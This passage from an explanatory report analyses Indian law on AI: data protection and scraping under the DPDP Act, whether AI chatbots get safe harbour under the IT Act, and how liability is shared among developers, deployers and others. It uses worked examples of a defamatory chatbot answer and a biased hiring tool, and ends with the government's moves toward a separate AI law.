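Under the Act, a developer generally needs consent to process personal data. Consent must be specific and informed, and it covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. Someone who agrees to let an app store her messages has not agreed to let the company train a model on them. The Act lists a few uses that do not require consent, such as responding to a medical emergency. Unlike European law, it has no general exception for a company's "legitimate interests", which developers in Europe often rely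 on for training.

But section 3 excludes a large amount of online data. The Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that somebody else had a legal duty to publish. The Act gives the example of a person who shares her data on social media while blogging her views.

Suppose a company in Pune scrapes a million public profiles from a professional networking site to train a chatbot. A nurse named Asha has listed her employers and qualifications there. Because she published these details herself, the company does not need her consent under the Act. A former colleague has also posted that Asha left a job because of depression. She did not make this public, and the colleague had no duty to publish it, so the Act applies and the company needs a lawful ground to use the information. The scraper collects both kinds of information in the same way and may be unable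 to tell them apart.

The Act does not settle whether the exclusion still applies if Asha later makes her profile private. The company could argue that it does, because she "made" the data public. Asha could reply that the exclusion should end when she withdraws the data. The company's reading would leave her with very little control over old posts.

The company might rely on the research exemption for the colleague's post. Section 17 exempts processing that is necessary for research, archiving or statistics, provided nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person and the processing meets standards in the Rules, such as using only necessary data and keeping it secure. Training a general chatbot might qualify if "research" is as broad here as Justice Bansal thought it was in copyright law, but a court might be less willing to extend an exemption that removes people's privacy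 rights. The exemption no longer applies if the company sells the model to hospitals to rank job applicants and the model uses the data to score Asha.

In that case, the duty of accuracy also matters. A developer that is likely to use personal data to make a decision about someone, or to disclose it to another company bound by the Act, must ensure that the data is complete, accurate and consistent. A false rumour about Asha's health would be a clear problem in a recruitment tool. The duty is harder to apply to a chatbot that occasionally invents facts about her, because there may be no stored record of the error for the developer to correct.

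Erasure is difficult for a similar reason. A person can ask a company to erase data that it processes with her consent, and the company must also erase data once the purpose for processing it has ended, unless another law requires the company to keep it. The company can easily delete a row from a training set, but the row's influence on a trained model is hard to remove without retraining the model on the remaining data. The Act does not specify whether erasure extends to the model's weights.

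The security duty, which the subcommittee did mention, also raises a difficulty specific to AI. The Act's definition of a personal data breach includes accidental disclosure that compromises confidentiality. If a chatbot reproduces a private phone number from its training data, the developer may have suffered a breach even though no intruder entered its systems. Failure to take reasonable security safeguards can lead to a penalty of up to ₹2.5 billion.

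### Dates and open questions

Most of these duties do not yet apply. When MeitY issued the DPDP Rules in November 2025, it set a timetable with three stages:

- The provisions establishing the Data Protection Board took effect at once.
- The provisions on consent managers, which are services through which people can give and withdraw consent, followed a year later, in November 2026.
- The provisions on consent, accuracy, security, erasure and the research exemption take effect after eighteen months, in May 2027.

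Until then, the main data protection rules are those under section 43A of the IT Act. They cover sensitive information such as passwords, health records and financial details, but exclude information freely available in the public domain. So the Pune company could scrape Asha's employment history today without breaking either law. But if it still has the colleague's post in May 2027, it will need a lawful ground to keep it, because the DPDP Act counts storage as processing.

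The 2025 Guidelines, published shortly before the Rules, cover the subject that the subcommittee left out, but they mostly list questions. These include how far the Act's exemptions cover training on publicly available personal data, and how widely to read "research" and "legitimate use". Others are whether the Act's limits on collection and purpose suit modern AI systems, and what role consent managers should have.

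The question about purpose may be the hardest. Consent under the Act must relate to a specified purpose, but a developer of a general-purpose model does not know everything its customers will use it for, so its notice could not list every use in advance. Asha would learn very little from a notice that mentioned only "training AI".

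## Who is liable when several parties build and run an AI system?

Indian law has no general rule for dividing liability among the parties that build and run an AI system. An injured person has to fit each party into an older category, such as publisher, intermediary or negligent supplier. The subcommittee proposed ways to trace who did what, but left open who should pay. It also said that companies supplying AI systems cannot assume they have safe harbour, which is probably right for chatbots. The government is now considering a separate AI law.

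### The ecosystem view

According to Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines*, the subcommittee divided the AI "ecosystem" into data principals (the people the data describes), data providers, developers, deployers and end users. The subcommittee thought a regulator who looks at only one of these groups can miss the source of a harm.

Suppose a hospital's diagnostic tool often misses tumours in older women. The clinic that supplied the training scans may have had few older patients, the developer may not have compared results by age, or the hospital may have used the tool for a purpose the developer warned against. Inspecting only the developer might uncover just one of these causes.

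The subcommittee hoped that its proposed digital identities would establish "liability chains" between the parties. Sridhar quotes its suggestion that technology could help identify "the allocation of regulatory obligations/liability across the value chain". The subcommittee also wanted voluntary commitments from industry, including publishing transparency reports, testing systems for weaknesses and inviting outside experts to review them.

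These measures would provide evidence but not allocate liability. A log can show that the hospital lowered the tool's sensitivity in May. A legal rule must determine whether the hospital should then compensate a patient, or share the cost with a developer who made the setting easy to misuse.

The five groups are also hard to distinguish. In *AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the law firm Anagram Partners criticised the subcommittee for not explaining how data principals, data providers and end users differ or overlap. The Centre for Internet & Society gave the example of a doctor who enters her own data into a diagnostic app and so belongs to all three groups. A government body may supply the data, develop the system, deploy it and use it. Basing duties on what each party does therefore makes more sense than giving each party a single label.

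Law students at the National Law Institute University in Bhopal pointed out that the draft report also omits integrators, the firms that adapt a developer's model for a deployer (Cell for Law and Technology, NLIU Bhopal, *Submission of Comments from Public on the Report on AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025). They wanted to add investors too, which is less convincing because an investor may influence a company's priorities without controlling how any particular system works.

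The Centre's more basic objection was that the subcommittee discussed responsibilities and liabilities but gave too little attention to affected people's rights and means of redress.

### The conditions of safe harbour

The subcommittee deferred the question of how AI affects safe harbour and made no recommendation on it. According to a *Hindustan Times* article reposted by SFIT Library (2025), it did note that AI providers and deployers cannot claim the immunity by default, because they often "select or modify the content".

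That phrase reflects one of the conditions in section 79 of the IT Act. Intermediaries must meet the first three conditions in the table below, unless they only provide access to a communication system, as a broadband provider does. All intermediaries must observe due diligence, and they lose their immunity if they help to commit the unlawful act or fail to remove material promptly after notice.

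A travel company might run a chatbot built on another firm's language model. A customer named Vikram asks the chatbot about a guesthouse in Jaipur, and it falsely says that the owner, Farah, was convicted of fraud. Vikram posts the answer on a social network, and Farah loses bookings.

| Condition | Travel company | Social network |
|---|---|---|
| Does not initiate the transmission | Probably met, because Vikram asked a question | Met, because Vikram chose to post |
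| Does not select the recipient | Probably met, because the answer goes to whoever asked | Probably met, although software ranks posts in users' feeds |
| Does not select or modify the content | Probably not met, because the chatbot composed the answer | Met, if the network leaves his words alone |
| Observes due diligence | Depends on its compliance with the IT Rules | Depends on its compliance with the IT Rules |
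| Removes unlawful material on notice | Depends on its response | Depends on its response |

The travel company's main problem is the third condition. It could argue that software wrote the answer without any employee choosing the words. In *MySpace v. Super Cassettes* (2016), the Delhi High Court held that automated changes to the format of users' uploads did not count as modifying their content. But MySpace's users had supplied the songs and videos, whereas Vikram supplied only a question.

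The result might be different if Vikram had asked for a post calling Farah a convicted fraudster, because the accusation would then have come from him and the company would have a better claim to immunity. A record of the prompt could therefore decide the case, which supports the subcommittee's interest in traceability. The drawback is that companies would have to keep more of their customers' conversations. The Bhopal students also warned that the subcommittee had not defined the "unlawful information" that the government might ask companies to trace.

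The Supreme Court read the notice condition narrowly in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), holding that an intermediary has "actual knowledge" of unlawful content only when it receives a court order or a government notice. A complaint from Farah would start the network's grievance procedure but would not by itself give the network actual knowledge.

In the 2025 Guidelines, MeitY takes much the same view as the subcommittee. It says the immunity appears not to apply to many systems that generate or modify content. The definition of an intermediary is broad enough to include cyber cafes, but MeitY finds it unclear how the definition applies to systems that generate data from prompts or autonomously. It therefore recommends amending the IT Act to specify how the law classifies AI systems, what obligations apply to them and how liability arises.

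In July 2026 the government answered that intermediary status depends on a service's function. This fits the Act, which defines an intermediary in relation to a "particular" electronic record. The travel company can be an intermediary for the hotel reviews its customers write without being one for its chatbot's answers. A service that mixes the two, such as a chatbot that summarises those reviews, is harder to classify.

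AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, complicate liability further. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body set up by NASSCOM, issued a guide on them in October 2026. If Vikram's agent had written and posted the accusation without asking him, it would be less clear who initiated the transmission. Section 11 of the IT Act attributes a record to its originator if a system programmed on the originator's behalf sent it automatically. Vikram might therefore count as the sender of a post he had never seen, but that would not settle whether he was at fault for its content.

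### Whom could Farah sue?

A company without safe harbour has lost a defence, but Farah must still prove that it committed a wrong to hold it liable.

Her simplest claim is against Vikram. In civil law, a person who repeats a defamatory statement publishes it again, and it is no defence that a chatbot wrote it first. Criminal defamation also requires that Vikram intended to harm her reputation, or knew or had reason to believe that the post would harm it. Some exceptions protect statements made in good faith, but good faith requires due care under the criminal code, and Vikram checked nothing. In practice, though, he may be anonymous or unable to pay.

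The travel company published the statement when its chatbot answered Vikram, because defamation requires communication to only one other person. Damages for that single answer might be small. To recover for the lost bookings, Farah would have to show that it was a natural consequence of the chatbot's answer that someone would share it. A "share" button on the chatbot would make this easier to show. A criminal case would be difficult while nobody at the company knew of the statement, but more plausible if Farah complained and the company let the chatbot keep repeating it.

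The model developer's liability depends on how it supplies the model. If the travel company sends each question to the developer's servers, the developer's system composes the answer, and Farah can argue that both companies published it. If the travel company downloaded the model and runs it on its own machines, the developer never handled the answer, so Farah would probably need to show that the developer had been negligent.

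The social network is the best protected. If it follows the IT Rules, Farah will probably need a court order to force it to remove the post. The labelling duties do not help her, because they do not cover AI-written text. If the network ignores the order, it risks losing its immunity for the post, but that risk may not deter it much yet. According to ThePrint, the home ministry told a parliamentary committee that no action had begun against any intermediary.

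### Consumer law, negligence and contract

The Bhopal students noted that the draft report does not mention whether the product liability chapter of the Consumer Protection Act, 2019 covers AI developers and distributors. The chapter would make little difference to Farah, because she did not buy anything from the travel company and the chapter's definition of harm covers injury, property damage and related distress but excludes commercial loss. It would be more useful to someone injured by a faulty AI-controlled insulin pump. It is doubtful whether the chapter covers software on its own, because the Act defines a product in terms of articles, goods and substances.

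Other parts of the Act deal with poor service and misleading advertising. A customer who loses money because a chatbot misstated a cancellation policy could complain of deficient service, although the Act excludes free services. Presumably the travel company would argue that the chatbot is free, and the customer would reply that it is part of a booking service he paid for. MeitY's 2025 Guidelines list the Act as a remedy for misleading claims about an AI service's reliability.

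A person can sue for negligence without having a contract with the defendant or having bought anything. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused the damage. Breach of the standard is the difficult part to prove for AI systems. A developer will say that every language model makes some false statements, and Farah will have to show that a reasonable developer would have done more, for instance by blocking unsupported claims about criminal convictions. The developer holds the test results that could prove this. Voluntary commitments might help her, since it is easier to argue that reasonable care includes a safeguard if most of the industry has promised to use it.

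The Internet Governance Project thinks contracts will and should settle many of these liabilities. It expects the businesses and consumers who use AI applications to negotiate liability with the sellers, much as developers already negotiate licences for training data. This works reasonably well between companies. The travel company can ask the developer for test results and an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses. The two companies also know better than a legislator which of them can prevent a given error more cheaply.

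It works less well for Vikram, who accepted standard terms he could not negotiate, and it does not work for Farah at all. In general, only the parties to a contract can sue under it, so even a generous indemnity gives her no claim. If neither company owes her anything under defamation or negligence law, the companies also have little reason to negotiate over her losses. Contracts can shift the cost of a claim between companies, but an outsider's claim has to come from some other source of law.

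The Project argues that obligations should depend on the application and sector, and it does not propose contracts for everything. It suggests that diagnostic software might need the same kind of review and liability as prescription drugs. Sectoral rules would still leave a gap for Farah, because no regulator treats a travel chatbot as a high-risk product.

### When the injured person does not know

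Farah at least knows what the chatbot wrote about her, but someone discriminated against by an AI system may not know that a system was involved.

Suppose Nandini applies for an engineering job and is rejected by email. The employer used software that ranks applicants by their resemblance to past employees, most of whom were men, and it marked her down for a two-year career break. The developer supplied a general ranking model, an integrator adjusted it with the employer's records, and the employer chose the cut-off score. Any of the three could have caused the problem or noticed it, but Nandini has only the rejection email to go on.

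In response to the subcommittee's open question about bias, the Internet Governance Project said that gender discrimination is already illegal in India, so a person could challenge an AI application under existing law if they could prove that it discriminates. The Code on Wages, 2019 supports this for hiring, since it prohibits sex discrimination in recruitment for the same or similar work. But an applicant would have to prove discrimination using other applicants' scores, which the employer holds.

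Nandini's case also involves indirect discrimination, because the software penalised career breaks rather than women as such. The Supreme Court recognised indirect discrimination in *Nitisha v. Union of India* (2021), a case about women army officers. But the constitutional right to equality mainly binds the state, so it is less certain how far the same reasoning applies to a private employer.

Data protection law will help only a little. From May 2027 people will be able to ask a company for a summary of the personal data it processes and what it does with that data, but they will not have a right to the reasons for a decision. According to a report described in Madhyamam's *Proposed AI framework may entrench bias against minorities, groups caution*, existing statutes may not cover harms from automated decisions, and marginalised communities often lack the money and institutional support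 to challenge opaque systems in court.

A bill in Parliament would address part of the problem. According to the legal news site Bar and Bench, it would require developers to disclose the reasons for AI-driven decisions that affect individuals, regularly audit their systems for bias, and withdraw significantly biased systems until they had corrected them. But the duty to give reasons seems to fall on the wrong party, because the employer made the decision about Nandini and the developer may never have heard of her.

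### Graded liability

MeitY's 2025 Guidelines propose a "graded" system in which a party's responsibility depends on its function, the level of risk and how much care it took. Obligations could include transparency reports, audits, content removal and grievance procedures. MeitY also wants organisations that deploy AI to offer complaint channels in several languages, which partly meets the Centre for Internet & Society's demand for redress.

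Grading responsibility by what each party does avoids some of the problems with fixed labels. An employer that retrains a hiring model on its own records would have more responsibility than one that uses the model unchanged. Grading responsibility by how much care each party takes also gives companies a reason to test their systems.

The proposal is incomplete as a way to compensate people. Suppose a court found the travel company 70 per cent responsible for Farah's loss and the developer 30 per cent. If the travel company went bankrupt, she might recover only 30 per cent, unless the law made each company liable for the whole amount and left them to settle the shares between themselves. The Guidelines do not specify which rule should apply, or who pays when everyone took reasonable care, although MeitY acknowledges that AI systems can cause harm despite reasonable precautions. It cites a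 Reserve Bank of India committee that favoured tolerance towards financial firms for first-time or one-off errors. Lenient penalties for such errors are defensible, but a customer loses as much from a firm's first mistake as from a later one.

### A separate AI law?

The subcommittee left legislation to the proposed Digital India Act, under which it wanted a sub-group to consider better grievance redress and a stronger system for deciding disputes. But Rishikaa and Singh found no significant progress on the Act since the government consulted on it in 2023. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*, a later parliamentary committee said the Act was still being formulated and recommended exploring a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI.

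In November 2025 MeitY concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage, and preferred to enforce existing laws and amend them where necessary. But in April 2026 a new official body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to advocate a single legal framework for AI companies, including chatbot developers (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*).

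The clearest change came from S. Krishnan, MeitY's top official. In January 2025 he said that existing laws were sufficient for AI intermediaries. On 3 July 2026 he said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He still thought existing law had been enough to deal with early concerns such as deepfakes, and he gave no timetable for a new law.

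Outlook Business' *What is safe harbour and why is India rethinking it* reports that, as part of this review, the government is examining whether AI companies should "continue" to receive the safe harbour protections that intermediaries have. "Continue" implies that AI companies already have these protections, but MeitY's own 2025 Guidelines treat that as doubtful for many generative systems. A new law could therefore confirm that chatbot companies lack immunity, or give them limited immunity for the first time.

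In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) argues that the content of the law matters more than whether it passes, and that the law should hold the state to the same standard as business. Holding the state to that standard bears directly on the ecosystem view, because a government department can both deploy a system and regulate it.

On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month, on subjects including safety, skills, inclusion and limits on harm (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). On 23 October he said that the risks of AI now warranted a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). The paper is now late, which his ministry, MeitY, attributes to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced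 AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 6 December 2026).
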